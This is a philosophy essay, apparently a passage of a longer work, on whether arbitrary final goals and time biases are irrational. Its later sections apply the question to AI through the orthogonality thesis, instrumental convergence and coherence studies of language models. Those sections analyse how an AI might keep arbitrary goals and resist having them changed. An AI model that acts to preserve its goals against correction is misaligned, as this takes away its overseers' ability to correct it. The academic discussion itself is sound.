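The comparison helps objectivists less than Chappell suggests. It shows that a norm can be acceptable even if nobody can justify it by appeal to something deeper. But someone who accepts such a norm for beliefs need not accept every norm that philosophers propose for goals, so objectivists still have to show that each of those is plausible.

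The same issue arises about choosing means. If everyone ought to take effective means to their ends, whatever they want, then at least one norm does not depend on desires. *Against All Reason?* points out that a Humean who accepts this norm seems to have no principled reason to reject others, and suggests that she should not accept it. A norm must be something people can reasonably be expected to follow but can also break, and the paper finds no version of this norm that meets both conditions. Christine Korsgaard drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, arguing that nobody is required to take the means to an end unless there are also norms about which ends to have.

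Sobel thinks no extra norm is needed, because having a reason to achieve something partly consists in having a reason to take the means to it. That may be enough to handle the gambler whose way of betting does not suit his own aim, but it does not cover Sobel's principle about future concerns.

### What each side takes for granted

Humeans like Hubin assume that wanting something for its own sake gives a person a reason to pursue it. They probably also need some norms about beliefs and, if Broome is right, some limit on which differences people may care about. Objectivists assume that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to avoid it, and that the day of the week on which it occurs does not matter. Neither side can prove its assumptions from anything more basic. Reasons come to an end in both views, so this is not a special weakness of either.

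Parfit thought some truths about reasons are self-evident. As Chappell explains, people can know that pain is bad much as they know that two and two make four, by understanding the claim and thinking clearly. He adds that people can be wrong about what is self-evident. John Rawls, for example, saw nothing irrational in a plan of life devoted to counting blades of grass. Shemmer calls this part of the debate a "trench war" of intuitions.

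The objectivist has a stronger case than Hubin on pain. Most people are more certain that they have a reason to avoid future agony than of any general theory about desires, so a theory that denies this has a serious problem. Sobel's version avoids the problem if his principle about future concerns is acceptable. But Hubin is right that calling a preference arbitrary does not show it is irrational, unless the critic can first defend a standard that applies to the person who has it.

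Clara is a harder case for both sides. An objectivist can say that her younger brother's life gives her a reason to help him whether or not she cares, and a Humean can't use Sobel's reply to the Agony Argument to agree. But people who are sure that his life matters are often less sure that a woman who ignores it is irrational and not just callous. The objectivist's assumption is therefore less secure here than in the case of a person's own agony.

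## Would the same charge condemn ordinary preferences?

Most people care more about their own pain than about a stranger's, and more about humans than about mice, but few could say exactly why. If an unexplained distinction makes Clara's goal irrational, these ordinary preferences may be irrational too. Readers who find that hard to believe have reason to doubt the charge against Clara.

Chappell once called the Tuesday man's indifference ad hoc, and suggested that his desires would be more coherent if he treated Tuesdays like other days. A reader of Chappell's blog replied that the same reasoning would carry the man much further:

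1. He wants to be happy on every day except Tuesday. The exception is ad hoc, so he should want to be happy every day.
2. It is also ad hoc to leave out other people, so he should want everyone to be happy.
3. It is ad hoc to leave out other organisms, so he should want all of them to be happy.
4. It is ad hoc to single out happiness, so he should want every organism to have as much as possible of every emotion.
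5. It is ad hoc to single out emotions and organisms, so he should want as much as possible of every characteristic of every object.

Someone who reached the last step would want his room to be both hotter and colder, and could never set the thermostat. The reader thought that the simplest preference ranks every outcome equally. Any other preference needs extra complexity to put one outcome above another, so the reader suspected that all preferences are arbitrary in the end.

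Chappell answered that only some distinctions matter. If people have reasons to want anything, he said, they surely have reasons to prefer happiness to misery, but it is very doubtful that they have reasons to prefer pains on Tuesdays. He can therefore stop the series by asking at each step whether the things left out have the feature that made the others worth caring about. Pain on Tuesday hurts, so the first exception fails this test. A stranger's pain and a dog's pain also hurt, and many people do come to care about both. But grief lacks what makes joy worth wanting, so the test gives the man no reason to take the fourth step.

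Chappell's answer depends very little on simplicity. A critic who objected only to the number of exceptions in a goal could not explain why the man shouldn't become indifferent to everything, which would leave no exceptions. Chappell rejects total indifference because he thinks some things matter, just as a physicist rejects the theory that nothing ever happens, however short it is, because things do happen.

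Simplicity may still be useful once a critic has assumed that much. Any two pains differ in countless ways, such as their dates and the colour of the ceiling above the sufferer, and hardly any of these differences could matter. So it is sensible to assume that a difference doesn't matter until somebody explains why it does.

### Dogs, cats and ice cream

Another reader asked Chappell whether it was irrational to prefer dogs to cats. Chappell pointed to relevant differences: dogs offer closer companionship, for example, and cats need less care. The reader then suggested a harder case, in which one person prefers redheads, another prefers blondes and a third has no preference, although they can infer nothing else about anyone from hair colour. It would be strange to call the third person more rational than the other two.

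Chappell replied by separating tastes from preferences. A taste is a fact about what someone's experiences are like, and he thought it could not be rationally criticised. A preference is a ranking that a person endorses on reflection and tends to act on. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, makes a similar point about ice cream. The difference between chocolate and vanilla may not give anyone a reason to choose one over the other, but a person does have a reason to choose a flavour she likes over one she doesn't. Her taste can even make a preference irrational. If she enjoys chocolate much more and has no other aim, such as leaving the last scoop for a friend, she makes a mistake by asking for vanilla.

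Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays could perhaps be a taste for Street's Indy, but for Parfit's man it is a preference in Chappell's sense, because he dislikes pain on Tuesdays as much as on other days.

The man might say instead that his taste concerns the prospect of pain. Suppose the thought of a mild pain on Wednesday makes him miserable for two days beforehand, while the thought of agony on Tuesday leaves him calm. His misery counts as suffering too. But if the agony is ten units of suffering, the mild pain one and the worrying two, then he suffers three units if he chooses Wednesday and ten if he chooses Tuesday. His calm gives him some reason to choose Tuesday, but far too little to justify the agony.

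Chappell drew the same line between feelings and preferences in *Temporal Neutrality* (2007). Parfit had pointed out that people grow more excited as a pleasure gets nearer, for instance when the lights go down in a theatre. Chappell thought this was reasonable because he would not later regret the excitement, whereas he would regret choosing a smaller pleasure over a greater one just because it came sooner.

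This distinction does not cover every ordinary preference. A football supporter may want her club to win a match even if she will never hear the result, so she does not want only an enjoyable experience. She may also admit that she would have supported the other club if she had grown up across town. Podgorski describes a view that would allow her preference. On this view, some grounds for a desire are rationally neutral, meaning that they provide no reason for or against it, and a person may have the desire anyway.

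Someone who holds that view can still object to the Tuesday man. Podgorski imagines someone called Garfield who hates having pain on Mondays. If Garfield used the day only to choose between two equal pains, few people would object. But he would also choose an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday over one with anaesthetic on a Monday, and there is a strong reason against that. Similarly, Clara could let her fondness for Pisa decide which of two equally sick people to help first. But if the younger brother's life gives her a reason to help him, a neutral fondness for other people does not cancel it.

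### A step and a slope

Many people care less about those who are farther away, but few of them think of themselves as Within-a-Mile Altruists. One difference may be that their concern fades gradually. The table compares a man whose concern drops from 1 to 0.1 at one mile with a woman whose concern for someone *d* miles away is 1/(1 + *d*).

| Distance in miles | His concern (step) | Her concern (slope) |
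|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.503 |
| 1.01 | 0.1 | 0.498 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Between 0.99 and 1.01 miles, his concern drops by 0.9 and hers by about 0.005. Parfit objected to lines like the man's, but left open whether distance might justify caring somewhat less. If it does, an extra 35 yards could justify only a tiny reduction like the woman's, not one as large as the man's.

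However, her slope involves many more distinctions than his step. He treats everyone beyond the mile alike, while she cares a little less about each person than about the one just nearer. She also cares less than he does about anyone more than nine miles away. The rate at which her concern falls is also arbitrary, and she has no better explanation for it than he has for his mile. If she measured *d* in kilometres, her concern at one mile would be about 0.38 instead of 0.5.

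Small differences can also add up to a large one. In a separate paper, Parfit (1984) imagined caring half as much about a pain if he could put it off for a year. If his concern fell by the same proportion every day, the daily drop would be only about 0.2 per cent. But after three years his concern would be an eighth of what it was, and he would accept up to eight times as much pain in exchange for the delay.

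A slope is therefore better than a step only if distance matters a little. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* describes a stricter view about time, on which it is arbitrary to give any weight to how far away an experience is. On that view, a slope is mistaken at every point, even though it has no sudden drop.

### Policies and final goals

Some sharp lines are harmless because people adopt them as a means to something else. A country needs a voting age, and eighteen may be no better than eighteen and a month, but age is much easier to check than maturity. One of Chappell's readers suggested that a man might decide to have all his unpleasant appointments on Tuesdays, so that they spoil only one day a week. Chappell agreed that this could be rational even if no reason favoured Tuesday over Thursday, but his complaint was about arbitrariness in people's ultimate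 ends.

Changing the circumstances usually shows whether someone draws a line for practical reasons or cares about the line itself. If the dentist offers the man with the policy a free anaesthetic, he will take it, because he wants his Tuesdays to be as painless as possible. The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays won't bother to book one. A woman who helps only people within a mile because she has no car will go further if a friend offers her a lift, but Parfit's altruist won't, because he doesn't care about people further away.

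The reader who suggested the Tuesday appointments also pointed out that nobody can care about everyone, so concern has to stop somewhere, and perhaps no stopping place is better than another. This is a good defence of a limit on what people do, but a weaker one of the altruist, who does not regret leaving out the families beyond the mile. A person who is too tired to read about another flood can still wish that somebody would help the victims.

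Policies can also turn into final goals. A nurse may train herself to think only about the patients on her own ward because she works better that way, and after twenty years she may no longer care about the patients next door. Her good reason for starting does not show that her present indifference is reasonable, any more than a hypnotist's good intentions would if he had induced it.

### Preferring pain to be over

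Philosophers have tested the charge of arbitrariness most thoroughly on an attitude that most people share, the preference for pain to be in the past rather than the future. In one of Parfit's examples, a patient wakes up in hospital with no memory of the day before. Either she had a ten-hour operation yesterday or she will have a one-hour operation later today, in both cases without anaesthetic. Most people would hope to have had the longer operation, although it involves nine more hours of pain.

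Philosophers call this future bias, the preference for pains to be in the past and pleasures in the future. Near bias is the preference for pleasures to come sooner and pains later. Timmerman's example, in *Review of Time Biases* (2020), is choosing a three-hour colonoscopy in eighteen months over a two-hour one today. Many philosophers have thought that near bias is irrational and future bias is not. Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argued in *Against Time Bias* (2015) that nobody can reasonably hold both views, and that people who reject near bias should not care when their pains and pleasures happen.

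Sullivan developed the argument in a book published in 2018. Campbell (2019), in a review called *Time Biases*, states its Non-Arbitrariness Principle, on which a prudentially rational person's preferences must be "insensitive to arbitrary differences". A difference is arbitrary in this sense if it gives the agent no reason, as far as her own interests go, to prefer one thing to the other. The argument against future bias is then short:

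1. A prudentially rational person's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences.
2. Whether a pain is past or future is an arbitrary difference.
3. The patient prefers the longer pain because it is past.
4. So her preference is irrational.

The principle has some support from cases unrelated to time. People often want more money for a mug they have owned for a while than they would pay for an identical one, and Sullivan thought the principle explained why this is a mistake.

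But the principle alone does not settle which differences are arbitrary. Sullivan describes it as an elementary requirement of consistency, and Podgorski objects that a person can prefer apples to oranges for no reason without contradicting anything else she wants. He also points out that the second step is false on some views of well-being. If a person's life goes better whenever she gets what she wants, the patient's wish for her pain to be past makes a past pain better for her, and the difference is no longer arbitrary. Garfield could defend his preference about Mondays in the same way. Anyone who uses the principle against the patient or Garfield must first reject the view that wanting something can create a reason to want it.

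Campbell found a difficulty in Sullivan's position, because Sullivan also held that a rational person wants her life to go as well as possible from now on. The patient's life from now on will go better if she had the long operation yesterday, so by this principle she should hope that she did. By Sullivan's other principle, that hope is irrational. Campbell suggested replacing the principle about life from now on with the principle that a rational person wants her whole life to go as well as possible.

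### Is the past different enough?

A defender of future bias needs a reason to care less about past pain than about future pain. One suggestion is that nobody can change the past. But people who knew they would be tortured this afternoon and could not prevent it would still mind that more than torture that was already over.

Others have appealed to the nature of time to justify future bias. Podgorski reviews the main theories and finds that none helps much. If only the present exists, past and future pains are equally unreal. If the past exists and the future does not, past pain should matter more. On the theory that would best support future bias, the future exists and the past no longer does, but almost nobody accepts that theory.

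Podgorski also describes a patient who can have a one-hour operation tomorrow or travel back to the Middle Ages for a two-hour one. Choosing the longer operation would be foolish even though it would be centuries in the past, because she would still have to go through it. *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* uses similar cases to argue that, if future bias is permissible, it is not because of the structure of time. People seem to care about what they have yet to experience, regardless of when it happens.

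The patient would probably explain her relief by saying "because it's over". Most people find this a complete explanation, but nobody would say the same of "because it's a Tuesday". Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, observes that most people have robust preferences that conflict with equal concern for every part of their lives. If these preferences are reasonable, a difference in timing can matter even though nobody can explain why. The Tuesday man could say the same about his preference. His critics would have to answer that, after careful thought, people find the difference between past and future important but not the difference between Tuesday and other days. They would again be relying on a judgment about which differences matter.

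### Dougherty's volunteer

In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty (2015) tried to weaken people's confidence in future bias by looking at what it would lead them to do. He imagined a woman, Victoria, who minds five hours of past pain only as much as one hour of future pain and discounts past pleasures at the same rate.

On Friday, Victoria is choosing between an hour of sunbathing, worth 10 units to her, and an hour of mowing, which she hates (−10) but which will give her a tidy lawn (15). Mowing totals only 5, so she sunbathes. Once the hour is over, she values the sunbathing at only 2. The mowing would now count as only −2 and the tidy lawn still as 15, for a total of 13. She wishes she had mowed, although she has learned nothing new about either option.

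She also volunteers to clear rubbish from a riverbank, and decides on Saturday that her fair share is five unpleasant hours. Once she has done them, they count only as much as one future hour, so by Saturday's standard she still owes four. After those four, her nine hours count as 1.8 and she owes another 3.2. If she kept reasoning like this, her total would approach 25 hours.

Dougherty thought these changes of mind were irrational, but admitted that some readers disagreed. Plenty of people enjoy a lazy afternoon and wish in the evening that they had done the chores. The riverbank example is more persuasive, though Victoria could avoid the problem by counting the hours she has worked, regardless of how she feels about them now. Dougherty hoped that several arguments together would weaken people's confidence in future bias, and did not claim that any single one would settle the matter.

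An earlier argument of his, from 2011, involves a patient who is also averse to risk. In Podgorski's version, Dolores has an even chance of a two-hour operation on Monday or a one-hour operation on Wednesday. Before Monday, she takes a nasty-tasting pill that would shorten the Monday operation by ten minutes and lengthen the Wednesday one by ten, because she prefers a smaller gap between the better and worse outcomes. On Tuesday, she has amnesia and cares only about future pain. She takes another nasty-tasting pill, which would shorten Wednesday's operation by ten minutes but give her ten minutes of pain on Wednesday if she has already had Monday's. Whichever operation she gets, the two pills together leave her total pain unchanged, so she has put up with their taste for no benefit.

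This argument applies to people whose preferences change over time, such as Parfit's original Tuesday man, but not to someone who is always indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. It also does not show that the difference between past and future is arbitrary.

### Can anyone compare a past pain with a future one?

Phillips (2021) argues in *Why Future-Bias Isn’t Rationally Evaluable* that future bias is neither rational nor irrational. She thinks people can assess a preference only if they can imagine both options, including everything relevant to the choice.

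In her example, a magician offers a man either a wonderful holiday in the past or a merely pleasant one in the future. To judge how enjoyable the past holiday would be, the man has to imagine it as if it were happening now. But he also has to imagine it as over, because that is why he prefers the future one. Phillips argues that he can't coherently imagine the same holiday as both past and present. He might instead imagine having fond memories of it, but the magician isn't offering him a memory.

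If she is right, people who think near bias is irrational no longer have to explain why future bias is any better. But her standard for assessing a preference seems too demanding. Someone who wonders whether a long illness in childhood was worse than a broken leg can first imagine how each felt and then remember that both are over. It is not clear why he must do both in one act of imagination.

Her argument also would not defend the man who consistently ignores pain on Tuesdays. A pain can be both present and on a Tuesday, so he can easily imagine what he claims not to mind.

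### What people say they prefer

In *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, Latham, Miller and colleagues (2024) looked for a different kind of arbitrariness, asking whether the strength of people's time biases depended on something that should not matter, such as the type of experience. Earlier philosophers had claimed that people are future-biased about pain but not about events like disgrace, and about themselves but not about others. Latham and colleagues report that recent experiments did not find either difference, although Sullivan cited evidence that people treat others' past and future pains alike.

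The participants, Americans recruited online, imagined taking a pill that prevents a fatal disease but causes three days of intense side effects at some time in the following year. Some imagined pleasant side effects and others unpleasant ones. They then imagined waking up unsure whether the side effects had already happened. They said whether they would rather have had them three days ago or have them tomorrow, and whether they would rather have them tomorrow or in five months.

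The researchers analyzed responses from 241 participants in one experiment and 503 in another, after excluding people who failed checks on their attention or understanding. They found no evidence that either bias depended on whether the experience was a sensation or a mood, or on which of four senses it involved. Future bias was more common for unpleasant side effects than for pleasant ones in the smaller experiment, but there was no clear difference in the larger one. In both, more people wanted unpleasant side effects tomorrow than in five months, perhaps to get them over with. This is the opposite of near bias. More than a quarter of the participants in each experiment had no preference on at least one question.

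Latham and colleagues think a critic could still build an argument on the difference between pleasant and unpleasant experiences, since it is hard to see why this difference should affect how much the past matters. The mixed results for future bias make it a weak basis for an argument. The participants also reported only their preferences, so their answers do not show whether they thought those preferences were rational.

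In *Future bias in action* (2020), an earlier survey of 1,462 people, Latham and other colleagues found significantly less future bias when people imagined being able to affect their own past experiences. This suggests that people care less about past pain partly because they usually cannot change it. But a habit that is useful when the past is fixed might still be a mistake in someone who merely hopes that the longer operation is behind her.

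### Family, friends and oneself

A critic of arbitrary lines also has to account for parents who care more about their own children than about other people's. Podgorski points out that nothing in a pain itself makes it mine or my child's, but caring more about those pains does not seem irrational. So it can't always be a mistake to care about something besides what a pain is like.

Living within a mile of a man's home is a relation to him, just as being his daughter is, so calling one a relation and the other only a position doesn't distinguish them. The difference, if there is one, is that people can explain why some relations matter. A woman may owe her parents something for raising her. Friends have shared experiences and made each other promises, some of them unspoken. A father can give his daughter things that nobody else can, such as her own father's attention at a school play.

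The altruist might borrow these explanations and say that he cares about his neighbours. If that were true, he would still care about an old neighbour who had moved a mile and a quarter away, and he would care less about a stranger who had just moved in next door. If he does neither, his concern depends on the one-mile boundary itself.

These explanations show why a father should go to his daughter's play, but less clearly why her toothache should matter more to him than another child's. Dale Dorsey, whose work Podgorski discusses, suggests that caring deeply about someone may itself be a reason to give her interests more weight. Podgorski replies that if "caring" only means giving someone's interests more weight, anyone could justify favouring people with green eyes simply by favouring them. If it means something more like love, the suggestion is more plausible, but Clara could not use it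 to defend her whole goal, since she has never met most of the people born near the tower.

Favouring oneself is harder to explain, because gratitude for one's upbringing can't be the reason. Some philosophers, including Parfit, have thought that people's concern for their future selves might depend on psychological connections, such as shared memories and values, which come in degrees. Podgorski tests this with a patient called Jekyll, who must take a pill that will change his personality and remove his memories for a day. He can have a painful one-hour operation before taking it, or a two-hour operation while it is working. Podgorski thinks he should clearly choose the shorter operation, though he will have little in common with the man who would suffer the longer one. If so, the pain seems to matter to Jekyll simply because he will be the one who feels it.

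Parfit hoped that people would come to care less about the boundaries between persons, and Adams disagreed strongly with his case for a more impersonal morality. Someone who sides with Adams accepts that "it will happen to me" can be a reason without further explanation. He can still criticise Clara, because a special reason to help one person is not a reason to ignore another. A mother may rescue her own son from a river before his friend, but once her son is safe, being his mother gives her no reason to leave the other boy in the water.

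## Is arbitrariness a reason to oppose an agent's goal?

People who want to stop Clara do not have to prove that she is irrational. In one online discussion, a reader of the Pisa example replied that he would not call the goal irrational, but would oppose it because it conflicted with his own goals. The arbitrariness did not bother him, and he was happy with arbitrary goals that suited his. His position seems to be this:

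1. No final goal is mistaken in itself, so Clara's is not.
2. He wants people to live wherever they were born. When Clara's goal gets in the way of that, he has a reason to work against her.
3. When an arbitrary goal serves what he wants, he has a reason to help it along.

He could therefore drive Clara to the garage so she can sell her car to pay the elder brother's surgeon, and take her phone the next day when she refuses to lend it to the younger brother. This would not be hypocritical, just as two couples can try to outbid each other for a house without either thinking the other is wrong to want it.

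He can correct Clara's facts, call her callous, offer her a trade or outvote her, but he can't tell her that her goal is a mistake. If she asks why his goal should win, he can only say that it is his, and she can give the same answer for hers.

### Opposing a goal and thinking it mistaken

An objectivist thinks the younger brother's life gives everyone a reason to help him, so Clara's goal would be mistaken even if everyone shared it. If someone planned to put a drug in the town's water that would give Clara's goal to anyone who drank it, the objectivist and the man who merely opposes Clara would both try to stop the plan. If they failed, nobody in the town would oppose Clara's goal any longer, and even the younger brother would no longer care whether he got his operation. According to the objectivist's theory, the whole town would be making a mistake, whereas on the other man's view the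 townspeople would merely have changed, although he would have thought it a terrible change before he drank the water.

In ordinary life, the difference mostly affects how people treat their own goals. An objectivist who has met Clara may wonder whether he draws a similar line, perhaps around his own country, and whether he is wrong to. Clara's opponent can ask whether he really wants what he thinks he wants, and whether his goals conflict, but he has nothing else to check. Being able to ask whether a goal is wrong seems to be an advantage of objectivism, but someone who is sure that his goals are correct may be less willing to compromise with people who don't share them.

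### A harmless oddity and a destructive principle

Walter spends his pension repainting park benches, but only those with an odd number of slats. He just wants these benches painted, and doesn't think they need it more than other benches or look better afterwards.

Ruth wants there to be no suffering, with no exceptions for place, date or species. After years of thought, she has concluded that the only sure way to end suffering is to painlessly kill every creature that can feel, and she has started work on a virus to do this.

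Walter's goal is as arbitrary as Clara's, but nobody has a reason to stop him. Almost everybody has an overwhelming reason to stop Ruth, even though her goal is general and easy to state. Arbitrariness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a goal to be worth resisting. If Ruth decided to spare everyone born within five miles of the Leaning Tower, her goal would be more arbitrary but slightly less terrible. An objectivist might say that she ignores everything that makes life good, and a Humean might say that he wants people to live, but neither objection depends on her goal being arbitrary.

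Clara's neighbours have reason to resist her because she would let the younger brother die, and they would have the same reason if she were indifferent to everyone. The distinction she draws matters more if her job requires impartiality. If she ran the ambulance service, families outside the circle could demand her removal because a dispatcher must treat equally urgent calls alike. But that demand rests on the duties of the job, and it would apply equally to a dispatcher with ordinary final goals who took bribes.

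### Must a good reason persuade?

The neighbours might prefer to change Clara's mind. On the Humean view, they can do this by argument only if something she already believes or cares about counts against her goal. Objectivists think there is a further reason that she could recognise, but they can't promise that she will.

Chappell accepted this in his exchange with the sceptical reader of his blog. The reader wanted a truth that any possible mind would accept by pure logic, such as a proof that preferring misery to happiness leads to a contradiction. Chappell answered that there is more to reason than logic, and that no law of physics guarantees that people will recognise a good reason when they come across it. If he is right, Clara's stubbornness doesn't show that the reason is bad.

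The reader replied that reasons of this kind seem to have no effects. Chappell himself held that facts about what people ought to do cause nothing, so the reader concluded that no observation could reveal them and that logic could derive one such fact only from another. Fingerprints are different because a finger's touch causes them. Later events may also show that a juror who keeps ignoring evidence was wrong, but nothing will ever happen to Clara that shows she was wrong.

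The complaint is fair if reasons are meant only to get Clara to lend her phone. Both sides would probably try to do that in the same ways, such as introducing her to the younger brother and hoping she warms to him. But reasons are also for people who haven't made up their minds. A couple wondering whether to raise their daughter to care only about people from Pisa want to know what is worth caring about, and learning what Clara finds convincing would not help them.

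### Would greater intelligence remove arbitrary goals?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He imagined an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He therefore argued against relying on a sufficiently intelligent machine to see for itself that an arbitrary goal is pointless, as some people expect it would.

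Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. This let him avoid the dispute between Parfit and the Humeans. He quoted Parfit's description of the Tuesday man but took no stand on whether the man is irrational. Even an irrational man could be excellent at planning, and so highly intelligent in this sense. A machine might likewise lack whatever sensitivity to reasons Parfit thought the man lacked, and still be very powerful.

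A machine devoted to counting sand would be no less capable if a reader objected to calling it intelligent. Bostrom wanted to know what such systems would do, and for that purpose their skill matters more than whether they meet a philosopher's standard of full rationality.

The thesis also does not depend on Hume's separate claim that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. Bostrom pointed out that even if some beliefs can motivate an agent, it might have desires that override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

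A program can plan well even when its goal is arbitrary. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program looks for the timetable with the least total pain, after multiplying each patient's pain by a weight for the day of the week. If all seven weights are 1, it treats every day alike. If somebody changes Tuesday's weight to 0, it will move the most painful operations to Tuesdays and search just as efficiently as before. The program plans as Parfit's man does, though it isn't really like him because it feels nothing.

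Stuart Armstrong observed in *General purpose intelligence* that some designs for artificial agents keep the goal separate from the planning in this way, so that a programmer could replace one goal with another. Many others, including artificial neural networks, do not, and for these he offered other arguments. In one, he noted that a person with a gun to his head will work hard and cleverly at almost any task, however pointless. He thought a designer could build the threatened worker and the gunman into one system, whose overall goal would be whatever the gunman demanded.

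Armstrong defended a narrower thesis than Bostrom's. He excluded goals too complicated for any agent to use, and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since a machine that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Anyone who denies this narrower thesis must say that, outside these exceptions, there is some goal no highly capable agent could have. Even a whole society that spent a million years and enormous resources trying to build an agent with that goal would then fail. This is hard to believe of Clara's goal, or of the steady Tuesday man's.

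He also distinguished two ways the thesis might fail for machines that people actually build. There might be a few goals that no such machine could have, or all such machines might end up with one of a small number of goals. Armstrong found the second especially implausible, because it would have to happen even when the designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. He quoted a commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

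A chess computer doesn't understand hunger, so it is a slightly unfair example to use against people who hope that understanding will bring concern. They have in mind a machine that understands what hunger is like and why people think it matters.

### Knowing that a goal is bad

Dung considers such a machine in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*. He mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence that cleverness improves moral judgment, partly because many of the scientists who fled were Jewish and had to leave for their own safety. But Dung is willing to suppose that a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than people, would know which goals were morally good and could reconsider its own goals, as Müller and Cannon argue that humans can.

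He denies that such an agent would usually have an instrumental reason to change its goals. If a player's only goal is for his football team to win, losing that goal would make his team less likely to win, since he might join the other side. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to save people from Pisa could recognize that this goal was arbitrary, accept everything Parfit says, and still keep it, because fewer Pisans would survive if it changed its goal.

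Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, need not change this. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are like mathematical ones, there is a decent chance that artificial agents will discover and adopt them. But it also notes that moral rules, unlike physical laws, can be broken. To conclude that agents who discover moral truths will adopt them, a realist also needs to assume that anyone who judges an act to be right is necessarily motivated to do it. Even then, as Bostrom pointed out, a machine could plan superbly but lack whatever it takes to grasp moral facts fully.

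Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether a rational agent has any instrumental reason to keep its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that an agent who abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. A critic simplified one of their examples in an online discussion of the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. If she doesn't press it, she will leave the wall unfinished on the second day, but by then she will no longer want it blue, so she won't be failing to pursue anything she wants.

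The critic replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses it. This seems right if her goal is simply for the wall to be blue, and not for it to be blue only as long as she wants it to be.

Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational, intelligence would not require it to drop an arbitrary one. The timing argument does not make a goal that depends on a circle around Pisa any easier to abandon than a concern for everyone.

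### Petersen's argument

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show from assumptions Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence might well turn out to be ethical:

1. Nobody can program a complicated final goal in full. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" does not settle whether staples count, or clips too small to hold any paper, or clips that nobody will be left to use.
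2. The machine must therefore work out what its goal is. It can do this by looking for the most coherent way to fit its beliefs together with possible versions of the goal.
3. A coherent plan requires cooperation with one's future selves. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so the machine will see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on the same project.
4. It will see no sharp line in the other direction either, so it will treat the aims of its designers, and eventually those of everyone else, as relevant to its own.
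5. Fitting one's goals together with everyone else's is very close to ethical reasoning.

The second step requires an account of how anyone could learn a final goal. If a machine changes its goal because the goal falls short of some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal. If there is no standard, the change is arbitrary, and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen answers that coherence is substantial enough to guide the change but too formal to count as a goal.

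Petersen supports the third step with Hortense, Street's name for someone like the Tuesday man except that her preferences change at midnight. She may have to hire thugs to drag her to the painful surgery she has booked. Bostrom had said that agents have an instrumental reason to stop their final goals from changing. Hortense's final goals seem to change twice a week, so Petersen concludes that she reasons badly about means by Bostrom's standard. But this criticism does not apply to the Tuesday man, whose goals never change.

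Clara's goal would probably survive the process too. Suppose engineers build a machine to save people born within five miles of the tower. They could not spell out in advance everything that counts as saving someone, so the machine might have to learn a great deal about what makes a life go well. But they could write the five-mile limit in one line of code. The machine could become very wise about the welfare of Pisans and still have no interest in anyone else.

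The fourth step might remove the circle if the machine had to take account of what everyone wants, but it is not clear why it would have to. A woman who learns that her parents hoped she would be a dentist can become a cellist without being incoherent. Smith's argument from agency similarly goes from one agent's success to a concern for others, and a Humean can resist both arguments in much the same way.

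Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He also admitted an important exception. If engineers could describe a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and shape, a machine might simply aim to make as many as possible and never need to learn more about what that goal was for.

The argument also assumes that a superintelligence would be exceptionally good at making its goals cohere. Evidence from language models is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that larger and more capable models have more coherent values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compared 16 models and did not find this pattern. In one test, the researchers varied an option in stages and checked whether a model's preferences moved steadily in one direction. On average, only 58 per cent of the comparisons passed the strictest form of the test. Some small models did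 about as well as much more capable ones.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes rather than values. They measured the share of a model's error that varied randomly between attempts, and found that it grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. In several settings, it was greater for larger models. Even if later models become perfectly coherent, they could still draw arbitrary lines, as the steady Tuesday man does.

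### What competition might favour

Bostrom and Armstrong mainly argued about which agents are possible. Bostrom added in a footnote that his thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Showing that an agent is possible does not show that it is likely, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often wrongly move from the claim that intelligent agents could have almost any goal to the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation.

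*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that started a debate on the forum LessWrong in 2026, is about which goals agents are likely to have. It grants that a machine devoted to paperclips is possible, but argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals already include becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open will have an advantage. It concludes that agents will tend to care about intelligence itself in the long run, but does not predict that they will be kind to people.

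Part of the argument is that a narrow goal takes effort to maintain, because the agent has to keep working out what the goal means as its picture of the world changes. If people one day live as computer programs, a machine with Clara's goal will have to decide where a copied person was born, while its rivals spend their effort on something more useful.

Critics replied that hardly anyone had denied that competition makes some goals more likely than others, and that the orthogonality thesis was about what a designer who understood intelligence could build, not what would emerge from a struggle between agents. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. The weak version requires only that for almost any goal and level of intelligence, there is some environment in which an agent could combine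 them. The strong version requires this in every environment. If the essay is right about competition, it counts against the strong version but not the weak one.

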